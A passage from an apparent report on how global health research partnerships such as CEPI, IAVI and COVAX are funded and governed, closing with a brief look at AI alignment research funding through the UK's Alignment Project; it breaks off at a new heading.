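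Defenders reply that companies would otherwise do nothing, and that the companies contribute too. Novartis has pledged $490 million for research on malaria and neglected diseases, according to Devex's *Why drug donation programs are a lifeline for NTD elimination efforts*. It also told Bloomberg, in *Novartis Wins Approval for First Malaria Medicine for Babies*, that it would supply its malaria drug for babies on a "largely not-for-profit basis". PDPs can also receive part of the reward. DNDi's share of the voucher for fexinidazole was worth €39 million, which paid for further research. DNDi received most of the money in 2025.

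For sleeping sickness the defenders are plainly right, because a few hundred poor patients do not make a commercial market. The criticism is stronger when a company can also sell the drug to travellers or in richer countries. In those cases a PDP should ask the company for more in return, but outsiders can seldom judge whether it did, because many of the contracts are secret.

### Where the research money comes from

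PDPs compete for a shrinking pool of money. In its annual G-FINDER survey, Impact Global Health (formerly Policy Cures Research) asks governments, charities and companies what they spent on research into neglected diseases. The total was $3.7 billion in 2023, down from $4.7 billion in 2018, according to Devex's *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases*.

The money is also concentrated in a few funders and diseases. In recent surveys the US government has provided nearly half, mostly through the NIH, and the Gates Foundation about a sixth. HIV, tuberculosis and malaria have received about 70 per cent. If the US stopped paying, all the other funders would have to nearly double their spending to replace its share. A 25 per cent limit can't protect a PDP from such a loss. DNDi received little American money directly, but it relies on universities and companies that draw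 on the same pool of funding.

The cuts have given PDPs more reason to work together. DNDi, MMV and GARDP, which develops antibiotics, recently signed a cooperation agreement, and DNDi and MMV now share a team that deals with drug regulators. DNDi had already transferred its two malaria drug combinations to MMV in 2015. Sharing staff is sensible, but it can save only a small part of the cost of a large trial.

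### IAVI and the search for an HIV vaccine

IAVI shows that a PDP can secure access terms from companies before it has a product. It began as the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative, under Seth Berkley, who later ran Gavi. Its early contracts let companies keep their patents, but IAVI could have the vaccine made elsewhere if a company would not supply poor countries at a reasonable price. These terms are untested because no HIV vaccine has reached the market.

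HIV changes so fast that antibodies against one strain usually don't work against the next. A few infected people eventually make antibodies that block many strains. IAVI and its partners collected blood from about 1,800 people with HIV, many of them in Africa, and in 2009 they isolated two powerful antibodies of this kind from one donor. From these antibodies, researchers learned about weak points on the virus that they had not known how to attack.

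A vaccine would have to get a healthy person's body to make such antibodies. The immune cells that can develop the ability to make them are very rare, so researchers designed a first injection to target and multiply these cells, with later injections to guide their development. In a trial called IAVI G001, 35 of the 36 people who received the vaccine produced the right kind of early cells. Trials published in 2025 extended this approach with mRNA vaccines, in Africa as well as the United States, although some volunteers developed hives and other skin reactions.

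None of these volunteers was protected against HIV, and nobody knows whether the later steps will work. Still, large trials of older designs had repeatedly failed, and G001 showed that a vaccine could start the intended process in almost everyone. Donors had paid for nearly three decades of work to reach that result. A funder that demanded a product every five years, as the early Grand Challenges grants came close to doing, would have stopped funding the work long before then.

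American support then declined. IAVI lost one of its main funders when USAID closed in 2025. The closure also stopped a South African-led vaccine programme, which had about $45 million in American funding, as it prepared to start a trial. In May 2025 the NIH told the two large research consortia at Duke University and Scripps Research, where IAVI has its antibody centre, that it would not renew their grants when they ended in 2026. The consortia programme had been worth $258 million over seven years. The NIH also paused support for trials of Moderna's HIV vaccine.

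Officials said they wanted to concentrate on existing ways to end HIV. This argument has some merit, because lenacapavir prevents almost all infections with two injections a year. But people have to keep coming back for the injections, and someone has to keep paying for them while the Global Fund is cutting its grants. The Gates Foundation still supports HIV vaccine research, but the US government had been paying for most of the world's work on it. Laboratories can keep the antibodies frozen, but trained staff and volunteers at African trial sites will be much harder to replace if the money returns in a few years.

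## CEPI, the pooled fund for epidemic vaccines

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays companies and universities to develop vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. Its work resembles that of the product development partnerships. But unlike the malaria drugs those partnerships develop, which patients need every year, a vaccine against a rare virus may go unused until an outbreak makes it urgent.

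The Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people between 2014 and 2016. Canadian government scientists had developed a promising vaccine about a decade earlier, but no company had taken it through large human trials, because there was little prospect of selling it. *The Intellectual Property of Vaccines* describes how the effort to bring the vaccine to market gained momentum only in 2015. By the time a trial showed that the vaccine worked, the epidemic was nearly over.

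A fund that had paid for the early trials in advance could have had doses ready to test within months. The idea gained support at a WHO meeting in Oslo in October 2015, according to *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships* (Halabi, Gostin et al., 2023). The governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the World Economic Forum founded CEPI at Davos in January 2017. Two years later it had raised $750 million of its first $1 billion target. *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens* (Ravelo, 2019) lists the main funders as Norway, Germany, Japan, Canada, Australia, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome. India and the World Economic Forum, also founders, were not on the list.

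### The board and the investors' council

CEPI's investors pay into a general fund. Under CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025), its board has 12 voting members. Governments and international organisations that invest in CEPI elect three, and foundations elect one. The board itself elects the other eight, who are independent. WHO attends without a vote.

Donors therefore hold a third of the votes, compared with 22 per cent on Gavi's board, which reserves seats for poor countries and vaccine makers. CEPI reserves none for the countries most at risk of epidemics, although some independent members have come from them.

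A simple majority of the members present decides most questions. If all 12 attend, the independents can outvote the investors. If only seven attend, the minimum for a meeting, the four investors can pass a motion on their own. Borrowing money or merging with another organisation takes nine votes, so the four investors can always block either.

As a second safeguard for investors, the Investors Council must approve any single investment above $100 million before the board decides. Every contributor to the general fund can send a representative to the council. Under CEPI's *Investors Council Terms of Reference* (2022), approval requires a majority of the votes cast, from investors who also account for more than half of the money.

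Suppose 20 investors vote on a $150 million contract. If the 12 smallest, who have provided 30 per cent of the money, support it and the eight largest oppose it, the contract fails. It also fails if the eight largest support it and the 12 smallest don't. Neither the big donors nor the small ones can commit the pooled money to a large contract without support from the other group.

Most grants are too small to reach the council. Under terms of reference from CEPI (2026), an executive committee can approve investments of up to $50 million, and the board can approve those between $50 million and $100 million. In August 2026, for example, CEPI awarded up to $16.5 million to Minapharm, an Egyptian company, to develop an Ebola vaccine.

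### Who chooses the diseases

CEPI started from a WHO list of diseases that could cause serious epidemics and lacked adequate vaccines or treatments. The list gave WHO a good deal of power over CEPI's priorities, even though WHO had no vote and made no large contribution. Halabi and colleagues report that early on, WHO wanted to protect its authority and avoid overlapping with CEPI on scientific priorities.

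CEPI's Portfolio Strategy and Management Board endorses recommendations on which diseases to fund, and selects and ends projects, according to CEPI's *Terms of Reference* (2025). The chair of the Scientific Advisory Committee attends meetings of the main board without a vote, and under the articles, no advisory committee can direct CEPI's business. The committee's scientists have less formal power than those on the Grand Challenges board, who chose the 14 problems.

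Investors can reject a large contract, but they can't add a disease to the list just by offering to pay for it from the general fund. They influence priorities mostly through the board members they elect and the strategy they agree to finance.

### The founders' shrinking share

CEPI's investor table for April 2026 shows $4.33 billion in contributions and pledges since 2017. Private donors account for $586 million of this, or 13.5 per cent. Wellcome gave about $281 million and the Gates Foundation about $275 million. Germany gave $776 million, more than the two foundations together.

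The foundations' share is small largely because governments paid for most of CEPI's emergency work on Covid-19. Excluding the Covid money, private donors provided 24 per cent of CEPI's funding in its first period and 19 per cent in its second, so their share has fallen by less than the overall figure suggests.

The voting rules soften the effect. Investors have four seats, and one of them is for foundations, although private donors have given only 13.5 per cent of the money. Wellcome and the Gates Foundation face little competition for that seat, because governments can't vote in the foundations' election and the two have supplied about 95 per cent of the private money. Germany has to compete with more than 30 governments for one of the other three seats.

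When the Investors Council counts money, it counts payments for the current period in full and payments for earlier periods at half their value. A founder that gave $200 million earlier and gives $50 million now therefore has the same weight as a newcomer that gives $150 million. But an investor belongs to the council only while it has a binding commitment to pay, so a founder that stops giving loses its vote.

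The two foundations have also tended to pay early. They pledged $300 million in January 2022, two months before CEPI's fundraising summit (Ravelo, 2022, *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*). Early money lets the staff start work and lets ministers join an effort that already has funding. Wellcome and the Gates Foundation probably still have more influence than their share of the money implies, but threatening to leave would no longer give them much power over CEPI, because the other donors could replace everything the two have given by paying about 15 per cent more.

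### The dispute over access to vaccines

Wellcome helped to shape CEPI's policy on access to vaccines but did not manage to preserve it. In 2017, legal experts from Wellcome, WHO and the medical charity MSF helped CEPI write rules to ensure that poor countries could get the vaccines it funded. The rules set requirements for prices and patents. CEPI would also publish a summary of each contract's main terms unless the board agreed there was an exceptional reason not to.

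CEPI later said the requirements had been "a barrier to many potential partners", but it did not name the companies or the terms they had refused. That makes it hard to judge whether a smaller change would have satisfied them.

In October 2018 the board considered a draft that would have let staff withhold a contract summary without asking the board. Joanne Liu, MSF's international president, objected at her last meeting as a board member. In December the board adopted an even weaker two-page statement of principles. Staff would summarise contracts for the board, but CEPI no longer made any commitment to the public. Ravelo reports that only seven voting members attended.

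In MSF's *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019), Liu and her colleague Els Torreele called the new policy "vague, toothless and weak". They said it no longer guaranteed affordable prices and gave the public no way to hold CEPI to its promises. MSF was also unhappy that nobody from civil society had replaced Liu, and that an executive of the drug company Takeda chaired the committee looking for new board members. CEPI answered that the committee had four other members, including representatives of the Gates Foundation and the German government.

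CEPI defended the policy as a move from a "rules-based" to a "principles-based" approach. It replied that each contract would contain legally binding access terms suited to the partner (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *exchange of letters between MSF and CEPI*, 2019). Gagandeep Kang, a board member who had missed the December vote, also supported the change and said the board needed to trust CEPI's managers to negotiate well. The board kept the policy.

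CEPI had a reasonable case for flexible prices, since a fixed rule might drive away the only company able to make a vaccine. But it could have negotiated each price separately and still published the result, and its argument about barriers does not explain why it dropped its promise to publish prices. Some companies might also have refused to let prices be published, to protect what they charge elsewhere.

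The board later set up a committee to check the access terms of every funding agreement, and by March 2020 MSF was "cautiously optimistic". The committee partly met MSF's demand for someone other than the negotiators to read the contracts, but it did not settle the argument about secrecy. Green (2023), in *Vaccine org CEPI under pressure to share pricing agreements*, reported that campaigners were again asking CEPI to publish its pricing terms in December 2023.

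### CEPI's Covid-19 vaccines

CEPI had existed for three years when Covid-19 appeared. It backed many vaccines at once, including those from Moderna, Novavax, Clover and the partnership between Oxford University and AstraZeneca. It also made agreements with suppliers of vials and of adjuvants, which strengthen the immune response to a vaccine. Some of the vaccines it backed failed. The University of Queensland abandoned its vaccine because it could cause false positive results in HIV tests, and CureVac withdrew its first one after it proved only 48 per cent effective in a trial.

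Halabi and colleagues consider the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine CEPI's clearest success, apart from helping to lead COVAX, the joint purchasing scheme. They cite an estimate that the vaccine saved 6 million lives in its first year. CEPI deserves only part of the credit, because governments also paid for the vaccine and many countries bought it directly. AstraZeneca's early promise to sell without profit owed a lot to pressure from its university partners.

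The same researchers read 28 of CEPI's Covid-19 agreements, with 17 partners, and found that CEPI got its best access terms from universities and from smaller, newer companies. A young company may need CEPI's money to build a factory, while a large one with orders from rich governments can do without it. CEPI says its contract terms depend partly on the "relative leverage" of the two sides. The researchers interviewed only people at CEPI, so the companies might describe the negotiations differently.

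### COVAX

COVAX combined CEPI's portfolio with Gavi's experience of buying vaccines. WHO advised on how to share the doses and worked with UNICEF to help countries prepare to use them. Richer governments were to pay for their own doses, while 92 low- and middle-income countries would receive subsidised ones from the same range of vaccines.

Joining the pool was valuable insurance for a government that could afford only one contract. If each vaccine has a 30 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, then joining a pool that backs 12 vaccines instead of backing one alone raises a government's chance of getting at least one that works from 30 per cent to about 99 per cent (1 − 0.7¹²).

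The pool offers much less to a government that can buy its own portfolio, and these were the governments whose money COVAX most needed. The US took stakes in six vaccines, which on the same assumptions gave it an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. Joining the pool would have raised that chance by only 11 percentage points and required the US to share the first doses.

COVAX aimed to distribute 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It had shipped about 1.1 billion by 15 January 2022, or 55 per cent of the target, and 1.72 billion by September 2022. CEPI now puts the total at nearly 2 billion and says those doses averted millions of deaths. Still, many people died waiting for doses that should have arrived in 2021. Nearly 85 per cent of all doses administered worldwide had gone to people in high-income and upper-middle-income countries, according to Halabi and colleagues.

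Rich governments had bought doses directly from the manufacturers. By March 2021 the US had bought more than a billion, all for its own population. India, one of CEPI's founders, then restricted exports during a severe outbreak, which delayed doses from the Serum Institute, a main supplier to COVAX. CEPI had negotiated rights to some of the vaccines it funded, but its contracts with companies did not bind governments that restricted exports.

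COVAX still probably did far more for poorer countries than they could have done by bidding alone. Its main weakness was that the governments paying for it also competed with it for the same doses. More money at the start would have helped it order sooner but not removed that conflict.

### The 2027–2031 strategy

Even after the pandemic, CEPI struggled to raise money. It asked for $3.5 billion in 2022 and had secured just over $1.5 billion by the end of its March summit, including $236 million left over from its Covid-19 work. Canada and Saudi Arabia, both earlier donors, pledged nothing at the summit. Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, said that donors who pay for research, unlike those who buy medicines, do not know what they will get. Jaume Vidal of the campaign group Health Action International suggested another reason: CEPI lacks the patients and community groups who campaign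 for the Global Fund. If so, CEPI may have lost funding as well as goodwill by keeping civil society at a distance.

CEPI launched its next strategy in February 2026. The main goal is to be able to produce a safe and effective vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. CEPI plans to do much of the work in advance by studying whole families of viruses and preparing vaccine technologies that developers can adapt quickly. It also wants access to factories that can make 1 to 2 billion doses in an emergency.

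The strategy will cost $3.6 billion over five years, and CEPI had $1.1 billion of that at the launch. The $1.1 billion was made up of funds carried over from donors such as the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, and early German pledges, according to Ravelo (2026), in *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*.

In May the European Union committed €73.7 million for 2026 and 2027, and Singapore committed $12 million for 2027–2030 (CEPI, 2026). In September Norway pledged $106 million and Britain pledged up to £100 million ($134 million), according to CEPI. Ethiopia also promised to keep contributing. Counting only half of the European money, on the assumption that half is for 2027, these pledges add up to about $300 million, or 12 per cent of the $2.5 billion CEPI still needed. Norway's pledge is close to the $111 million it offered in 2022, but Britain's is more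 than a third below its previous £160 million.

The pledges announced in May and September included none from the US. In 2022 the US had promised CEPI $150 million over three years, and Congress had approved another $100 million. IPPS (2026), the secretariat that monitors the 100-day goal, warned in January that progress remained "heavily dependent on a small number of funders".

The world is still far from that goal. On 19 May 2026, CEPI described an outbreak of Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus as "deeply concerning". On 27 August, 100 days later, it announced funding for a fifth vaccine against the virus, Minapharm's, which still needed laboratory work before its first human trial. By 13 September, the Democratic Republic of Congo had confirmed more than 7,200 cases and reported over 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026).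 No vaccine against the virus had yet been licensed. CEPI had more vaccine candidates than the world had in 2014, but researchers were again preparing trials while people died of a form of Ebola.

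## What the partnerships have in common and where they differ

The table compares the partnerships by how they combine money, who decides and how funders leave. Shares are based on all money received so far unless the entry gives a different basis.

| Partnership | Form of co-funding | Largest funder's share | Who sets priorities | Exit or renewal | Age or end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Parallel | NIH, probably over half of the human sequencing | Each funder for its own centres, within shared targets | Each funder could end its own grants | 1990–2003 |
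| UK Biobank | Joint core funding, plus company money for particular data | Wellcome and the MRC, 46% each at the start | The board, though companies influence what it measures | Core commitments run to 2029 | Recruitment began in 2006 |
| Grand Challenges, first round | One main funder with small partners | Gates Foundation, 93% | A scientific board, within the foundation's purpose | About five years, with no promise of renewal | Launched 2003; first grants ran out in 2010 |
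| India Alliance | Matched, paid into one trust | Indian government, 67% of the current phase | Both funders | India's cabinet must approve each phase | Since 2008; new awards until 2030–31 |
| Avahan | Foundation first, government later | Gates Foundation, until the handover | The foundation, then the government | Handover in three rounds | Began 2003; last round 2012 |
| Polio eradication | Parallel, under a common budget | Gates Foundation, 28% | A board of the main partners | Dissolves after eradication | Since 1988 |
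| Gavi | Pooled | Four main donors, 65% together | A board with 27 votes | Donors pledge every five years | Since 2000 |
| Pneumococcal commitment | Binding pull funding | Italy, 42% | The contract and WHO's product standards | Donors could stop only in narrow circumstances | Signed 2009; supply contracts of at least ten years |
| Global Fund | Pooled | United States, 34% | Countries, within limits set by the board and staff | Donors pledge every three years | Since 2002 |
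| Product development partnerships | Grants to a non-profit | Gates Foundation, about half of MMV; Britain, 22% of DNDi in 2025 | Managers and boards, with scientific advice | Each grant ends separately | MMV since 1999, DNDi since 2003 |
| CEPI | Pooled | Germany, 18% | The board and a portfolio committee, starting from a WHO list | Donors pledge for each five-year strategy | Since 2017 |

### Why some partnerships last

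Four features might explain why a partnership lasts: a measurable goal, a separate legal body, a funder that can commit early, and a division of tasks that lets each funder make its own decisions. Cases that fit each feature are easy to find, so the cases that fit worst are a better test.

A measurable goal seems to have kept the polio partners together, but the India Alliance has lasted since 2008 without one. It supports promising scientists, a task with no end point, and there is little evidence of what its fellowships have achieved. Having a measurable goal has sometimes made the polio programme look bad, because it has missed every deadline since 2000. Its funders have probably stayed mainly because the virus would spread again if they stopped paying for the programme.

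The polio programme is also the strongest counterexample to the idea that a partnership needs a separate legal body. It has run for 38 years without one, and this helped keep the United States in the partnership after the country left WHO.

A funder that is able to commit money early may also stop funding early. The Gates Foundation committed money to Grand Challenges quickly, then let many of the first grants lapse. The Global Fund has lasted much longer, although nearly all its money comes from governments, which are slower to commit.

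The Global Fund doesn't fit the division of tasks well either, because donors hand their money to a joint board and governments can't earmark it. But a donor can keep control of its other money. *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025*, a report by the American health policy research group KFF and the UN's AIDS programme, UNAIDS, found that the US spent $3.9 billion on HIV through its own programmes that year and only $672 million through multilateral organisations, mainly the Global Fund. Controlling the larger sum may make it easier for the US to share decisions about the smaller one. This can't fully explain why donors share control, since 11 of the 15 main donors gave most of their HIV money through multilateral organisations.

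So none of the four features is necessary. A more common feature is that a funder could contribute less without leaving. The MRC paid for a much smaller part of the Sanger Centre's work than Wellcome had hoped. Wellcome let its share of the India Alliance fall from a half to a third, and Britain cut its pledge to Gavi by almost a quarter. A partnership with rigid shares might have broken up over any of these. The drawback is that partners can't count on each other's future shares.

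### Two HIV vaccine partnerships that lost their independence or their funding

All these partnerships are well known, partly because they lasted or achieved something. Failed partnerships might have had the same features.

The Global HIV Vaccine Enterprise, which coordinated research and helped raise money for it, had a goal as clear as eradicating polio, but it did not stay independent. It began in 2003, according to the International AIDS Society's *Global HIV Vaccine Enterprise*, and later became a free-standing organisation. A strategic review then found that it could work more efficiently inside a host, according to *Global HIV Vaccine Enterprise Announces New Collaboration with the International AIDS Society* (2017), an announcement reprinted in Kampala Medical and Public Health Journal. In 2018 it became a programme of the society, which is an association of HIV professionals. Laboratories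 could probably carry on without the Enterprise, so its members had little reason to pay for a separate office.

ADVANCE, an HIV vaccine programme run by IAVI and funded by the US government through USAID, ended much more abruptly. Avahan's local groups had up to nine months to prepare for their handover, whereas IAVI (2025) announced ADVANCE's closure the day after USAID sent a termination notice on 26 February 2025. IAVI laid off about 90 per cent of the programme's staff, according to GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for global health research. IAVI survived because it was a separate organisation with other donors, but ADVANCE had no second funder large enough to keep it going.

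Two cases from one field can't fully correct the bias. Partnerships that collapsed during planning are even harder to study, because they may have left no public record.

### Does power follow money?

In Grand Challenges, the main funder held most of the power. The Gates Foundation paid for nearly everything and decided the programme's purpose, its budget and when to end it, while outside scientists and officials chose problems within that purpose.

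The Gates Foundation shares one of the Global Fund's 20 votes, so its formal power there also roughly matches its 5 per cent of the money. The United States is the exception, with one vote and a third of the money.

Wellcome's influence on the genome project changed much faster than its share of the funding. In May 1998, its decision to sequence a third of the genome made the American agencies more determined. A few months later, the Americans considered a new sequencing method without consulting Wellcome.

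A funder's influence seems to depend less on its share of the funding than on how easily the others could replace it. The Global Fund's other donors could easily replace the Gates Foundation, but the foundation's partners in Grand Challenges could not have. No amount of money could have quickly replaced the Sanger Centre. But this explains only the influence a funder has because it could leave. Funders can also influence which problems get attention in the first place.

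### Earmarked money and the agenda

Sridhar (2012), in *Who Sets the Global Health Research Agenda?*, argued that donors have increasingly taken that decision away from international organisations through "multi-bi" financing. In this arrangement, a donor pays a multilateral organisation but restricts the money to a purpose the donor chooses, much as in a bilateral programme. She included newer organisations with narrow aims, such as Gavi and the Global Fund. She thought donors like multi-bi financing because they can bypass an organisation's governing body, tie money to results and see more easily where it goes.

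Her main evidence is WHO's budget, which grew from $1.6 billion for 1998–99 to $4.2 billion for 2008–09. Extra-budgetary money, which individual donors direct, rose from 49 to 77 per cent of the total. About 95 per cent of the growth therefore came from money that WHO's member states did not jointly control. In 2008–09, infectious diseases received 60 per cent of the extra-budgetary money but only 25 per cent of the regular budget. Non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, received 3.9 per cent of the extra-budgetary money and 8 per cent of the regular budget.

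These percentages show that donors had different priorities, but not that other diseases lost money. Donors gave WHO about $127 million for non-communicable diseases (3.9 per cent of extra-budgetary funds), which was more than the roughly $77 million from the regular budget (8 per cent of a much smaller total). They gave about 15 times as much for infectious diseases, which must have affected whom WHO hired and what its managers spent their time on.

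Sridhar was right to include the Global Fund. It doesn't let governments earmark money for a country or programme, but donors still restrict their money by choosing a fund for three diseases. A country that most needs diabetes clinics has to seek funding for them elsewhere.

Her warning that donors would favour short-term gains has proved less accurate. Donors have funded polio eradication and IAVI's vaccine research for decades, though the early Grand Challenges grants fit her argument.

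Kumar, Khosla and McCoy argue in *Decolonising global health research* (2024) that researchers design projects to suit funders, who prefer technology and quick, measurable results. They also report that 82 per cent of the Gates Foundation's grant money in 2021 went to recipients in high-income countries. That figure probably exaggerates the imbalance, because Gavi and the Global Fund, which the foundation supports, are based in Geneva but spend most of their money on poorer countries. Their stronger point is that poorer countries have little say partly because they pay for so little of the research. India now pays two-thirds of the India Alliance's budget, and the programme has moved closer to the government's priorities.

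### Foundations in German health policy

Most research on foundations' influence looks at poorer countries or international organisations. Gerdkamp, Luetke Lanfer and Saint (2026), in *Private capital in a public field*, studied Germany, a major donor. They interviewed 11 people in June and July 2025: three academics and two each from government, civil society, the private sector and foundations. The interviews averaged 45 minutes. They sorted the answers by the roles and effects that interviewees attributed to foundations, mainly the Gates Foundation and Wellcome.

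The interviewees described four roles: giving grants, promoting particular themes, supplying knowledge and bringing people together. Some thought this work had kept Germany committed to global health. Others said it had narrowed the debate to diseases and technologies with measurable results, drawing attention away from health systems and social conditions. One government interviewee described "a self-sustaining industry" in which the Gates Foundation funds the Global Fund, the fund pays NGOs, and the NGOs lobby governments for more money. If so, the foundation has more influence on the Global Fund than its 5 per cent share suggests.

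Public pledges can also pressure governments. One interviewee recalled a conference in Berlin where the chancellor pledged €50 million and Bill Gates then announced $1.5 billion, "a shaming moment for the Government".

The study is small and began as a master's thesis. The researchers approached 29 people, including nine in government and nine in foundations, but only two from each of these groups took part. Some people declined because they feared being identified or harming their careers. These refusals may have skewed the sample, but they also suggest that people in the field consider it risky to talk about foundations.

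The interviews record opinions and don't trace any particular German decision to a foundation's influence. Grant records show that the foundations have become more active in Germany. The Gates Foundation made 55 grants to German recipients in 2005–2014 and 201 in 2015–2026, while Wellcome's funding there rose from £4.6 million to £75.4 million. These increases make the interviewees' account of growing influence plausible but don't show how much German policy would have differed without the foundations.

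### Do foundations fund what governments neglect?

Several of the German interviewees instead blamed governments, saying that foundations became powerful because states had underfunded international health bodies. This view supports the defence that foundations pay for work nobody else would.

Sleeping sickness supports that defence, since neither companies nor most governments had much reason to develop a drug for a few hundred poor patients a year. HIV does not, because a foundation that funds HIV work is joining governments that already support it. Donor governments spent $8.3 billion on HIV in 2024, according to KFF. Interviewees associated the Gates Foundation mainly with HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and polio, all of which have had large public programmes.

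Governments may be making the defence more convincing by cutting aid. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects that bilateral aid for malaria could fall by up to 60 per cent between 2024 and 2026.

One civil society interviewee asked why the world should need a Gates Foundation when governments could tax private wealth and spend the money themselves. Taxation would give voters more control over how the money is spent. But governments that are cutting aid might well spend the extra revenue at home, so people in poorer countries could lose the foundation's money and get little in return.

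### What the partners fight about

Late or missing government money has done the most direct damage. The Global Fund cut about 11 per cent of the $13.1 billion planned for 2023–2025 from grants it had already awarded, according to figures in Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations*. The next allocation is about 8 per cent below the reduced figure. Researchers at the Center for Global Development complained that the fund had published no clear rationale for how it distributed the cuts.

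Government money can be delayed even after a decision to release it. Three weeks after the US said it would release Gavi's $600 million immediately, Bush Center's *Global Health Update* (2026) still described the transfer as expected "soon". The pneumococcal scheme handled delays best, because its donors had signed binding agreements with the World Bank. Avahan's reserves also helped during the handover, but they could not make up for a government that stopped paying years later. Fixed funding ratios made delays worse at the India Alliance, where Wellcome had to wait for the Indian cabinet.

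When a single donor sets conditions, a board can limit what the donor gets but can't make it pay. In the thimerosal dispute, Gavi's board rules and its money from other donors helped it get softer terms. Conditions can also remain after the laws behind them expire. According to KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review*, the 33 per cent limit on US payments to the Global Fund lapsed in March 2025 and no longer applies unless Congress restores it in other legislation, but the latest US pledge still includes a two-to-one matching condition.

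Disputes over access and price have been easier to manage when funders settled the terms before paying. The genome project's funders wrote the Bermuda Principles into their grants, and UK Biobank gave companies a fixed period of exclusive access. The pneumococcal contract capped the price in advance, so companies could invest with some confidence, though MSF thought the cap was too high. CEPI dropped its rule on publishing contract terms, so outsiders could not check whether its private agreements were fair.

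These designs have dealt least well with accountability. The Global Fund's published inspections give outsiders more information than the trustee-led inquiry at UK Biobank, but the fund's board can dismiss the inspector general, as it did in 2012. The polio programme's independent monitors can criticise it but can't change its budget. Kumar and colleagues object that no independent body holds foundations' board members accountable for what they choose to fund. A partnership's rules can't solve that, because they apply only after a foundation has decided to join.

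### Which forms withstood the cuts

Total health aid fell by 12 per cent in 2025, to its lowest level since 2012, and by another 5 per cent in 2026, a fall of about 16 per cent in two years. The two annual figures are estimates by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which the Gates Foundation supports, in Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026).

Governments' own bilateral programmes have fared much worse. They provided $17.6 billion for health in 2024, according to the OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026), which projects a fall of 29 to 46 per cent by 2026. The range is wide because it is unclear how much the US will spend on health from its shrinking aid budget. The institute's total has fallen less partly because it also includes foundations and development banks.

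Pooling money did little to protect HIV funding from cuts. In 2025, bilateral funding fell by 26 per cent and multilateral funding by 23 per cent, according to KFF. The US cut its own HIV programmes by 28 per cent and its multilateral payments by 47 per cent, with the multilateral cut partly due to the timing of payments to the Global Fund. Multilateral funding would have fallen much further if other governments had not kept their contributions steady. Funding from donor governments fell by 65 per cent for UNAIDS and 21 per cent for the Global Fund.

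According to the OECD, core funding rose by 6.4 per cent for the World Bank and 11.9 per cent for regional development banks in 2025, because donors were still paying for multi-year rounds they had agreed earlier. Core funding for UN organisations fell by 27 per cent. These figures cover all aid, not just health. The OECD expects the banks' funding to fall in 2026, so the long commitments may only have delayed the cuts. The delay still helps, because the banks can keep spending while countries adjust. Regional banks increased their health funding by about 32 per cent in 2026, while Gavi's spending fell by 15 per cent.

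Multi-year pledges don't guarantee this protection. The Global Fund's donors also make them, but by November 2026 the US had paid only about half of its pledge for 2023–2025.

The Gates Foundation, which has its own endowment, increased its health aid by 4 per cent in 2026, or $249 million. Britain and the US together cut theirs by almost $1.6 billion, over six times as much. One foundation employee told Gerdkamp and colleagues, "Philanthropy can't replace government funding, it's just too much." But the cuts have made the foundation more important. The institute's figures imply that it gave about $6.5 billion in 2026, compared with about $7.7 billion from the US, though both figures are approximate. The foundation may soon be the largest source of health aid, and it is due to close in less than 20 years.

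Governments in low-income countries responded by raising their own health spending per person by an average of 8 per cent a year between 2024 and 2026. Total health spending per person in those countries still fell by 3 per cent a year, because they had relied heavily on foreign money.

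## Which lessons carry over to AI safety research funding

Developers train advanced AI systems on huge amounts of data instead of writing out rules for their behaviour, so they can't be sure how a system will act in a new situation. Some AI safety researchers test systems for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Others study what happens inside a system, or build controls to limit the damage if it misbehaves. Alignment research is the study of how to build AI that follows human intent and stays under human oversight, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

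### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the institute, a research body within the British government, launched a joint fund called the Alignment Project with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million and 16 backers. They include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences, venture investors, and four technology companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

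Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If those 60 receive the whole £27 million, the average grant is £450,000.

Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* from the UK AI Security Institute, an adviser spends four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its proposal, and a separate panel then assesses it. Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria. The guidance does not explain what happens if the funders disagree.

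OpenAI joined after experts had vetted the proposals. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence the selection and only allowed the fund to support more projects. That is plausible given how late it joined, but in a later round OpenAI could score applications like any other funder. The advisory board also includes a Google DeepMind employee and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a non-profit that won a grant. There is no sign that Bengio took part in that decision, but such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field.

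A second round was due to open in the summer of 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* states that applications are closed and a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Members of the team that ran the fund have left to start a non-profit called Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist. Their departure may explain the change of plan. Resolution's only funder is Coefficient Giving, which distributes money mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It gave Resolution $160 million, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

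### Two earlier funds

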